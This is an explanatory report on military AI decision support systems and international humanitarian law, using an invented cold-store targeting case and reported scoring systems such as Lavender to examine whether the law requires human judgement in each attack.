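# Military decision support systems, human dignity and human judgement in armed conflict

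## Military decision support systems and the rules on attack

A military decision support system is software that collects and analyses data and gives a person descriptions, predictions or recommendations to inform a decision that the person makes. Armed forces use such software for supply, maintenance, staffing and war games, and increasingly for targeting, which means choosing whom or what to attack, where, when and with which weapon. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, imposes duties on the people who make those choices. Several of these duties depend on what a person knew, checked and weighed before the attack, so it matters how much of that work software now does.

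Decision support software long predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees, branching chains of questions to which they gradually added more expert knowledge. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a rule-based tool that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. The same figures always produce the same answer, and an officer can check the calculation on paper.

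In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rule from examples. Developers give a program a large set of them, such as aerial photographs in which people have marked the lorries, and the algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its guesses match the marks as closely as possible. The program ends up relying on whatever features helped it match them, perhaps the wheelbase and the shadow, or perhaps the colour of the road on which lorries happened to stand in the training photographs. Nobody chose those features. Zhou and Greipl, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a researcher at the Geneva Academy, pointed out in 2024 that such systems can select some data points and rank them above others without human intervention. Engineers call such a model a black box. It may be just as repeatable as the fuel formula, but its rule is spread over a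 vast number of parameters that no one wrote and that are very hard to interpret. An analyst who doubts the answer cannot check it by redoing the calculation by hand and must look for other evidence.

Such models also tend to fail in conditions unlike those for which developers built them. Armies at war constantly meet unfamiliar conditions, partly because their enemies try to disguise themselves. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that users may barely notice a failure until it has done serious harm.

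Military decision support systems produce descriptions, predictions and recommendations, and one system may produce any or all of these. A description organises existing data from sensors and files. Palantir's MetaConstellation, one of the products that Wood and colleagues discuss, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, and picks out vehicles, buildings and changes in terrain. A prediction estimates what the data doesn't record, such as where enemy troops will move or how many civilians a bomb would kill. A recommendation proposes an action, such as attacking a particular site first or using a particular weapon. These three labels describe an output's form better than its effect. For example, "Probable ammunition store", printed over a photograph of a roof, is a description, but a tired officer could easily read it as nominating a target. Nadibaidze and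 colleagues are wary even of the word "support", because some of these systems seem to reduce the human role they are meant to support.

Public debate turned to decision support systems late, largely because of reports of their use in Gaza and Ukraine. For a decade diplomats had concentrated on autonomous weapon systems, which the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI define as systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. These weapons need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines among them. They differ from decision support systems mainly in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a soldier attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision support system leads to a death only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

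That safeguard depends on how a force sets up its equipment. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile system. In manual mode an operator fires at the target the system has selected, while in auto-fire mode the system engages the target by itself. The same system can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on its configuration and its operators' orders.

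### One target, from sensor to strike

Armed forces divide targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several national doctrines into a cycle of four phases: setting objectives, finding targets and matching weapons to them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and forces return to earlier ones. Autonomous weapons are used in the third phase, while decision support can be used in any of them, though its use in setting objectives is probably still mostly an aspiration.

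*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates the tempo. In it, algorithms flag twelve suspicious sites in a month, and an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against one man. The case below and its figures are also invented. It concerns a building, a cold store at the edge of a market town behind the enemy's front line.

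The search for a target starts with decisions made by people. For example, a commander wants to cut the enemy's supply of rockets, so staff choose a district to search and which sensors to use. For a month, satellites photograph the area, drones film its roads, and receivers log radio and telephone traffic. Software compares each new photograph with the last one and sorts hours of video that no analyst would have time to watch.

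Suppose a model trained on pictures of earlier rocket depots flags a cold store used for apples. Lorries come at night, someone has piled earth against the north wall, and the model gives the site a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The analyst has to ask what else would produce the same picture. Growers also move apples at night in a hot September, and piled earth insulates a cold store. The analyst might request a drone pass at loading time, or find out whether anyone has a source in the town. Someone also made a targeting decision months earlier, when they chose the score above which a site appears on the analyst's screen.

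The software ranks the cold store fourth on a list of 31 sites, ordered by expected effect on the enemy's rocket fire. People then vet the proposed targets. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer that specialists in the law of targeting wrote during the 2026 war in Iran, describes the usual process. Staff, with legal review, check whether each target meets the definition of a lawful objective and fits the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how a force may fire. They use no-strike lists of hospitals, schools and other protected places, and restricted lists of lawful targets that need extra scrutiny or a more senior signature. Passing this vetting does not authorise an attack. The ranking affects which targets get close scrutiny, because staff with time for only five will concentrate on the top five.

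The software then helps to choose the weapon. For each combination of bomb, fuse, angle and hour, it forecasts the chance of destroying the store and the civilian deaths and damage that the attack would cause. The forecast of civilian harm is called a collateral damage estimate. The software recommends a medium-sized bomb at three in the morning, with a 90 per cent chance of success and two civilian deaths. (Blanchard and Bruun cite a real example of such software, a chatbot that an American company advertised for advice on munitions.) A weapons officer can ask how the software arrived at two deaths. If the population figures date from a pre-war census and displaced families have since moved into the workshop next door, the estimate is wrong despite its precision.

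A commander receives the file as a single page with a photograph, a score, a rank, a weapon and an estimate of the expected deaths. The commander decides whether destroying the store is worth those deaths, and may refuse, send the file back, or ask for another hour or a smaller bomb. If the commander signs, an aircrew carries out the strike. Tracking software keeps the building in the sights and marks vehicles in the yard. The crew watch the live picture for changes, such as a bus at the gate, and can call off the attack.

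The software compares photographs taken before and after the strike and reports that the roof is gone. The photographs may not show whether the cold store held rockets or apples, or whether anyone was inside, so people have to find out. The answer affects later strikes. If staff record the cold store as a confirmed depot without checking, developers may train the next model on the mistake.

This file took days to prepare. When a target appears suddenly and may soon move, staff go through the same steps in far less time, but Just Security stresses that the legal standards are just as strict.

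### What the law asks of an attacker

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains the fullest written version of most of those standards. Its basic rule is distinction, which Article 48 sets out. The parties to a conflict must distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and must direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective.

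For objects, Article 52 sets a two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object's status can therefore change. If the enemy kept rockets in a cold store in spring and removed them in June, the store is a civilian object again by September, unless there is reason to expect the rockets back. A model trained on spring photographs will not reflect that change unless someone supplies newer data.

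The Protocol also covers cases where the facts are unclear. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about the use of an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using it for military action. Neither provision sets a numerical threshold for doubt. The cold store's score of 0.83 measures how closely the site resembles the depots in the training pictures, not how much doubt there is about its use. Even if developers had carefully converted a score into a probability, it would not show how much uncertainty the law tolerates.

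An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected incidental civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, compliance depends on the judgement the attacker made beforehand, on the information reasonably available. A strike that kills no one may therefore still have broken the rule.

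Article 57, on precautions, comes closest to describing the work of the people in the cold store case. It requires constant care, in all military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacks that would breach proportionality. The analyst's extra drone pass is an attempt to verify the target, and the timing, three in the morning, is a choice of method. If a bus at the gate makes it apparent that the expected harm has become excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the strike. Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

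Article 57 also requires that, where several military objectives offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. The software in the example ranked thirty-one sites only by their effect on rocket fire. Staff who work down such a list from the top could miss a lower-ranked site that offers almost the same military advantage and stands in an empty field.

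### Which states the rules bind

As a treaty, the Protocol binds only its parties, and it applies to international armed conflicts. Switzerland is the treaty's depositary, and its Federal Department of Foreign Affairs lists 174 parties in *Protocole additionnel aux Conventions de Genève du 12 août 1949*. The United States and Iran signed on 12 December 1977 but never ratified, and Israel does not appear in the document. Human Rights Watch (2026) accordingly treated none of the three as a party when it set out the law on the war in Iran.

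They remain bound by customary international law, which arises from general practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Human Rights Watch and Just Security both hold that the Protocol's core rules on targeting generally reflect custom. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) finds that state practice establishes proportionality as a customary rule in both international and non-international conflicts. This matters for wars between a state and an armed group, such as the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah. The ICRC's online casebook describes the rules that protect civilians from attack as mostly very similar in the two kinds of conflict.

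States have not always agreed on the presumption of civilian status. According to Lawfare, the US Department of Defense denied in the 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual that customary international law contained such a presumption. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the department's earlier reasoning that a presumption might encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep fighters apart from civilians, and so put civilians in more danger. The department reversed its position in 2023. Its press release, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Protocol instead applies its presumption in cases of doubt. Under the American wording, the presumption's effect on a commander who has a machine's score depends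 largely on whether the score alone counts as information indicating a military objective.

The United States does not accept that customary international law includes the general duty of constant care, but the ICRC and the experts at Just Security think it does. The United States also treats some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, including oil, as military objectives, while many states require a closer link to military action. Developers who train a model to find "military objectives" have to choose between these views when they label their examples, and whoever uses the model relies on that choice.

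All these duties require someone to verify, to weigh and, if necessary, to refuse. The cold store's file could reach the commander with each of those tasks apparently done. A commander who read the page, saw nothing odd and signed within seconds would be what Zhou and Greipl call a human rubber stamp. But if every output was correct, the strike may be exactly the one that a careful commander would have ordered after an hour with the evidence. This raises the question of what is lost if the person approving the strike adds nothing of their own.

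## Whether the law requires human judgement

A commander who approves the strike on the cold store after a glance at the page may be ordering an attack that looks lawful in every respect an outsider could check. Whether the commander has still broken the law depends on whether IHL requires a person to judge each attack, or only requires that attacks hit lawful targets and that the attacker takes reasonable care. The ICRC believes that a person must judge each attack. The treaties support this view better for some decisions than for others, and states have endorsed it only in general terms.

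### What counts as human judgement

Human judgement is a person's own assessment of the facts and reasons in a case, made with the knowledge, time and power to decide otherwise. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, lists similar conditions for the decision-maker: training, information, time and procedures. The person does not have to gather all the evidence personally or disagree with the software. A commander who asks what the score of 0.83 measures, hears about the apple harvest, sends for a drone pass and then agrees with the recommendation has exercised judgement. A rough test is whether different evidence would have changed the decision. This commander would have stopped if the file had contained a clear sign that growers were storing apples, while the commander who only glanced at the page would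 probably still have signed.

Having "a human in the loop" means only that someone took part between the sensor and the strike, though officials often cite it as proof of judgement. That person may only pass the file on. Adding more people doesn't necessarily help, since each may assume a colleague has already checked.

A power of veto comes closer to human judgement, because a person who cannot refuse isn't deciding anything. But someone who has only a veto reacts to whatever the software proposes, and may never see an alternative further down the list, such as a site in an empty field. If the attack goes ahead unless they object, running out of time has the same effect as consenting. They may also lack the information that would give them a reason to object.

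People also confuse judgement with control over a weapon, which means being able to aim it, limit where and for how long it operates, and call it off. An aircrew with perfect control over a guided bomb can still choose the wrong target and hit a store full of apples. An artillery officer may have thought very carefully before firing a shell, even though it cannot be recalled. The debate about autonomous weapons has concentrated on control, so its conclusions apply only partly to decision support.

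### The ICRC's argument

The fullest recent statement of the ICRC's position is the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated April 2025. Its reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. IHL binds people and holds them to account. Software can neither obey a law nor break one.
2. The rules on attack call for assessments of context, such as whether a building is a military objective at the time.
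3. A person whom the law requires to make such an assessment cannot hand it over to a machine.
4. Software may therefore inform the assessment but must not replace it.

Zhou and Greipl put the conclusion in almost the same words, writing that outputs "can inform but must not replace human judgement".

The ICRC takes a moderate position. It accepts that commanders may use decision support systems, and it notes that some states already compute their estimates of civilian casualties, which commanders treat as one source of information about proportionality. Its example of a system replacing human judgement is someone launching an attack based solely on an output, instead of considering all the information reasonably available.

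The word "solely" leaves a large middle ground. In the cold store case, the five pieces of information on the commander's page are not all independent. Software picked out the photograph, and the rank and the weapon both depend on the score being right. The estimate of deaths may too, since a rocket depot would have no apple packers inside. If the model has mistaken a cold store for a depot, the whole page misleads in the same direction. The ICRC warns about this kind of error, which can spread from one system to others that build on it. To catch it, the commander needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as the analyst's drone pass or a source in the town.

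### Whether the premises hold

Hardly anyone disputes that IHL binds people. The US Department of Defense disagrees with the ICRC on several points of targeting law, but its Law of War Manual also places the duties on persons rather than on weapons. Many treaty duties formally fall on the parties to a conflict, meaning states and armed groups, but these act through people, and Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

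Still, this premise establishes less than it seems to, because a person can be answerable for a result while leaving the work to someone or something else. Company directors, for example, can be liable for false accounts even if they did not prepare them.

Some rules require more assessment of context than others. Deciding whether a vehicle is a battle tank mostly requires recognising it. Deciding whether a man with a rifle outside a village is a fighter requires knowledge of the village, and judging proportionality is harder still. Zhou and Greipl argued in 2024 that AI performs well on goals that engineers can turn into mathematical problems, such as where to position forces, but that the qualitative evaluations in IHL cannot be converted into formulas or numbers.

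That argument is weaker now, because large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, work without anyone writing a formula. Such a model could easily write a sensible paragraph on why growers pile earth against a wall. According to Human Rights Watch, militaries are building these models into command platforms to summarise intelligence and generate courses of action.

Engineers can test whether a model recognises tanks by showing it photographs of known tanks. They can't score its assessments of excessive harm in the same way, because competent commanders and lawyers disagree about the right answers. The ICRC adds that data can lose their value quickly once fighting starts. These are good reasons to distrust software on questions of context, but a better system would weaken them, and they don't show that the law reserves those questions for people.

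The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a person cannot hand the assessment over. The ICRC bases this claim on whom the duties address. If the law requires a commander to determine whether an attack is lawful, the commander must do so personally. The natural objection is that commanders hand over such work every day. The head of an air campaign relies on analysts to verify the targets, lawyers to vet them and weapons officers to forecast the damage, and nobody thinks that this is unlawful in itself.

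The best reply is that IHL binds the staff too. An analyst who verifies a target does so under a legal duty, and the commander can question the analyst about the assessment. Unlike software, both can be held legally accountable.

This reply works for whole assessments but not for everything that goes into them, because staff also rely on radar, maps and blast tables, which have no duties either. An assessment therefore has to be distinguished from its inputs. This is fairly easy for proportionality. The forecast of two deaths is an input, and the decision that the rockets are worth two deaths is the assessment.

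When the question is whether the cold store is a military objective, there is almost no difference between informing an officer's judgement and replacing it. Once the officer accepts that the enemy keeps rockets there, it follows almost automatically that the store is a military objective. Software that supplies that fact has supplied most of the judgement, even if the officer formally drew the legal conclusion. Human Rights Watch makes a related point about operators who cannot see that an inference is unreliable. Such operators apply the law to an account of events that they cannot check. "Inform, not replace" is therefore a clearer rule for weighing harm than for identifying targets, and armed forces use much of this software to identify targets.

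### The silence of the treaties

No article of the Geneva Conventions or of Additional Protocol I explicitly requires a human being to decide on an attack. The ICRC concedes that IHL does not explicitly prohibit or regulate military uses of AI. The lack of an explicit requirement for a human decision looks more significant because the drafters did specify a decision-maker elsewhere. If there is doubt about whether a captured person is entitled to prisoner-of-war status, the Third Geneva Convention leaves the question to a "competent tribunal". The Protocol's rules on attack are less specific about who decides. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, but does not specify to whom it must become apparent.

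In 1977 only people could plan an attack or decide on one, so the Protocol's drafters arguably had no reason to require this explicitly. But their assumption that people would make these decisions does not amount to a rule that they must. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, by contrast, explicitly requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. When automated driving arrived, the parties adopted an amendment, in force since 2022, that allows an automated system to satisfy this requirement on certain conditions. If the convention had only assumed that vehicles would have drivers, governments could have argued that it needed no amendment. Supporters of machine decisions in war can argue the same about the Protocol.

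However, the Protocol's wording counts against them. Article 57 requires attackers to "refrain from deciding to launch" a disproportionate attack, which presupposes that somebody decides.

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it explained how it read these articles, declaring that commanders have to base decisions on "their assessment of the information from all sources" reasonably available to them at the time. Several other states made similar declarations. Governments wanted to protect their officers from being judged with hindsight, and they weren't thinking about machine learning. Even so, the wording fits the ICRC's view well, because a program's output can be one of the sources while the commander makes the assessment. The declarations are good evidence that, under existing law, a person is supposed to assess the information, but they give little indication of how thoroughly.

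### Results and reasonable care

Another objection is that someone has to decide, but the law is not concerned with how they think. On this view, IHL exists to limit suffering, and accurate targeting is what protects civilians. If a well-tested system misidentified buildings half as often as analysts do, following it would be the careful choice, and a commander who overruled it on a hunch would be putting civilians at risk to feel in charge.

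Much of this is right. Proportionality depends on what a reasonable attacker would have expected, and that standard does not require the actual attacker to reason in a particular way. If the cold store really was a depot and the expected harm was small, the commander who glanced at the page may have complied with both proportionality and distinction.

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target works differently, because it governs conduct. A driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing breaks the law even if nobody is hurt. Similarly, a commander who had an hour to verify a target but took five seconds has probably failed to do everything feasible, unless the staff had already checked it properly. The law therefore regulates part of how a decision is made, at least by requiring people to make the checks they can.

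Which precautions are feasible depends on the time available, and armed forces buy this software largely to save time. Human Rights Watch argues that a force which chooses a faster method cannot then use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. The argument is convincing when the target is a cold store, because the attack can wait until the next day. It is harder to apply to a mobile rocket launcher that will drive off in ten minutes whatever software the attacker uses. In that case the enemy's movements limit the time available, and a faster system may leave the officer more of it to think.

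The time available to consider each strike also depends on staffing. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, cites a Ukrainian ministry's statement that DELTA, a digital combat system, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, or one every 43 seconds. Hundreds of officers working in parallel could give each strike proper attention at that rate, but a handful could not. A force that used the software to cut its targeting staff would itself have caused the shortage of time.

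The appeal to results also requires someone to know that the system is more accurate where it will be used. According to Human Rights Watch, simulations and operational tests give only a partial picture of how these systems fail, and data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. A commander who follows the software because of its record is therefore judging that the record applies to the current place and time. Even people who care only about results still need human judgement, though much of it moves from individual targets to choosing, testing and limiting the system.

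The remaining dispute is whether judgement at that level is enough. The text of Article 57 suggests that it isn't, because it refers to "an attack" and "the objectives to be attacked", and conditions change between attacks. The most defensible reading is a modest version of the ICRC's conclusion, that for every attack at least one person bound by the law must assess the available information and be able to refuse. Existing law does not clearly require that person to check each output independently or to spend any particular time on it. Armed forces settle such questions in their own policies.

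### American and British policy

The best-known national standard is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't fix a level, because what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation. The requirement concerns design, so a weapon that makes judgement possible can satisfy it even if nobody exercises that judgement.

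The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it applies to only some decision support software. Semi-autonomous weapons include those that alert an operator to possible targets or rank the ones selected, so software built into such a weapon falls under the standard. On an ordinary reading, a program at headquarters that recommends a cold store for an air strike is not a weapon system. The guided bomb that destroys the store could fully comply with the directive because an officer approved the target, even though the software found and recommended it.

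According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, American forces used one system affected by this gap, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on the meaning of "autonomous weapons", the directive's central category, and calls for updated definitions.

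American policy in 2026 has favoured speed. In June President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported. In the autumn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described guidance that followed two months after the proposal. (The Pentagon's separate dispute with the AI company Anthropic is mainly relevant to who bears responsibility.)

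Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This is a weaker requirement than human judgement, since a person who only forwards a file is involved. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, a briefing by a group critical of such weapons, calls the policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness". It also reports that 26 companies have won places in a British Army scheme to develop machine-learning software for targeting decisions. The tender concentrated on what the ministry calls the "Decide" element of the targeting cycle. The ministry's requirement does not seem to cover this kind of software, just as Directive 3000.09 does not cover the Pentagon's headquarters software.

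Britain's Digital Targeting Web is a set of connected systems intended to help the armed forces make and carry out targeting decisions faster. POST reports that the first elements were due in 2026. Human Rights Watch describes an earlier prototype, ASGARD, which British forces tried out during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a study from the defence institute RUSI, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill count this shortening of decision time among the sources of friction in modern targeting. Whatever the ministry's policy covers, Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 applies to officers who use these systems in an international armed conflict.

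### What states have accepted at the United Nations

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain as a whole. The ICRC welcomed the resolution's affirmation that international law, including IHL, applies to military AI, and its recognition that a "human-centric" approach is necessary. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and "human-centric" is a flexible term, which the ICRC itself uses to mean both a focus on the people whom AI may harm and an emphasis on the duties of the people who use it. A government could vote for the resolution and still maintain that the most human-centric choice is whichever software kills the fewest civilians.

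The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, a follow-up to its 2024 resolution, on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations press service. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but objected that the new one risked starting down a path towards global governance, which it called unwelcome and unhelpful.

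The Assembly has been more explicit about nuclear weapons. In the same session it demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Explicit requirements of human control get less support. This resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists among the opponents Britain, France, Russia and the United States, which are some of the states with the most at stake.

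Resolution 80/58 also led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, which Klare calls the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the only consensus was that more consultation would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments use the following months to prepare further steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

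Britain was still describing its aims cautiously. When a member of parliament asked how the government was working with others to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office said in a written answer on 20 October 2026 that it was working on follow-up discussions at the UN to build understanding of opportunities, risks and practical ways to reduce the risks, but did not mention a new treaty.

The diplomatic decision that autumn concerned autonomous weapons instead. In November, states met to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument. According to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they committed to developing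 regulations by 2028. In the version CNA carried, opposition from arms-producing countries such as the United States and Russia left open whether those measures would be binding. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the cold store, because a person approves the strike there.

### Claims about existing law and calls for new law

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. These would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For decision support systems, by contrast, the ICRC claims that existing law already requires human judgement, though it leaves room for additional legal instruments where these prove necessary. It offers "preliminary recommendations" on design, testing, legal review and use. One is that decision support systems must not produce target profiles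 or recommendations that feed directly into weapons designed or used to attack people autonomously.

Human Rights Watch also argues from existing law, which it wants states to clarify, but it goes further. It asks states to identify where new law may be necessary, and it calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until rules and safeguards are in place. This is a political demand and doesn't depend on showing that every such use is already illegal. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch also cite ethics and human dignity, which would give grounds for preserving human judgement even if the treaties did not.

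When campaigners ask for new rules, opponents can take the request as an admission that existing rules permit the practice. This may explain why the ICRC wants new rules on autonomous weapons to "clarify and formalize" limits while building on existing law. Relying on national policy carries a different risk, because a government that regards human judgement as a policy can lower the standard without admitting any breach of law. In its 2024 report on challenges to IHL, the ICRC complains that some states, when praised for protecting civilians, describe their conduct as voluntary good practice, which implies that the law requires much less.

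The Pentagon may already see it that way. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) summarises Western reporting on a revision of American targeting doctrine. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and its account is second-hand, so it deserves caution. According to that account, the doctrine states that humans initiate actions under the current rules and describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control.

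## Identifying people as targets from data

An analyst who doubted the score of the invented cold store could send a drone to look at the building. An analyst has much less to photograph when the target is a suspected fighter who lives with his family and wears no uniform. Intelligence services look for such people in records of ordinary life, such as whom they phone, where they sleep and how often they move. Machine learning lets a service search the records of a whole population at once.

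### How a system scores a person

Developers start with people whom the intelligence service already believes to be fighters. For each one they collect features, meaning facts that a computer can count or compare. Examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Abraham (2024) cites these examples in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They come from a 2021 book by a general whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit.

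An algorithm then searches for a rule that gives the known fighters high scores and most other people low ones. The program uses that rule to score everyone the service holds data on. Someone picks a threshold, and the system flags everybody who scores above it.

The features also have innocent explanations. Fighters change phones to avoid surveillance, but other people change them because the old one broke or a relative needed it. A fighter's contacts include his unit, his brother, his landlord and the man who repairs his motorbike. War makes these misleading signs more common, because families fleeing bombs may change address several times in a month and borrow whatever phone they can. A model trained before the war may then give them higher scores although their allegiance hasn't changed.

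Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may target a member of the enemy's fighting forces, or a civilian for as long as that civilian takes a direct part in hostilities. A person's score measures only how closely their data resemble the training examples, which is at most evidence of status. A courier who carries orders between five houses and a nurse who changes dressings in the same houses could leave almost identical location records.

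Lawyers also disagree about who counts as a member. The ICRC's 2009 guidance includes only people whose continuous function in an armed group is to fight, while the United States takes a broader view that could include the group's cook. Developers have to choose a definition when they label training examples. The difference matters in Gaza because Hamas, whose military wing Israel was fighting, also ran the government, including police and rescue services. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, an Israeli scoring system, objected that the training examples included civil defence workers. If so, the developers had trained the program to look for people who weren't fighters, and a test against the same labels would have scored those mistakes as correct.

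Direct participation in hostilities is even harder to identify from data, because it is temporary. A man who drove ammunition to the front in March but never joined the armed group is a civilian whom nobody may attack in September, when he is selling vegetables. Yet a score computed from a year of data might hardly change. Knowing exactly who someone is does not help much either. Facial recognition can verify a person's identity, as the Lieber Institute points out, but it cannot establish whether that person is a civilian, or a fighter whom the law protects because he is wounded or has surrendered.

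### Why a small error rate can flag thousands of civilians

Suppose a system scores 500,000 men, of whom 20,000 are fighters and the rest civilians (all figures here are invented). It correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters, or 18,000 men, and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the 480,000 civilians, or 9,600 men. About 35 per cent of the 27,600 men it flags are therefore civilians.

The risk to any one civilian is small, but the list contains many civilians because they outnumber fighters by 24 to 1. Statisticians call the proportion of fighters in the population, here 4 per cent, the base rate. A lower base rate raises the share of civilians on the list even if the program stays the same. If only 5,000 of the men were fighters, this system would flag 4,500 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so 69 per cent of the list would be civilians.

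Moving the threshold changes the mixture:

| Threshold | Share of fighters flagged | Share of civilians flagged | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 19,000 | 24,000 | 56% |
| Original | 90% | 2% | 18,000 | 9,600 | 35% |
| High | 60% | 0.3% | 12,000 | 1,440 | 11% |
| Very high | 30% | 0.05% | 6,000 | 240 | 4% |

When a force lowers the threshold to get a longer target list, civilians usually make up a larger share of the list. Lowering it from the high threshold to the original one adds 6,000 fighters and 8,160 civilians. Lowering it from the original to the low one adds another 1,000 fighters and 14,400 civilians.

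A claim that a system is "90 per cent accurate" can therefore mean several things. It may mean that the system finds 90 per cent of the fighters, which is true at the original threshold even though more than a third of the people on the list are civilians. It may mean that 90 per cent of the people on the list are fighters, which is roughly true at the high threshold. Or it may mean that the system classifies 90 per cent of all the men correctly, which would be a poor result here, since a program that flagged nobody would be right about 96 per cent of them. A commander with a list of names needs the second figure, calculated for the threshold in use that day.

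### What journalists reported from Gaza

The best-known reports of such a system come from the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Abraham's investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They described Lavender as a program that marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, down to the lowest ranks. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that Lavender rated how likely each of Gaza's more than two million people was to belong to these groups, and that the army then treated anyone above a threshold as a member.

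According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. One of them told the Guardian that this was the peak and that the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* also reported this testimony.

The officers put the error rate at about 10 per cent. According to Abraham, staff checked a sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged and judged nine in ten correct, after which the army gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists. This error rate is useful because it measures the share of listed people who were wrongly flagged. Applied to 37,000 names, it would mean about 3,700 people. But the staff tested only one version of the list, and a lower threshold for flagging people would probably have raised the error rate. The result also depended on what the checkers counted as correct,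 since a person can have a link to Hamas without fighting for it.

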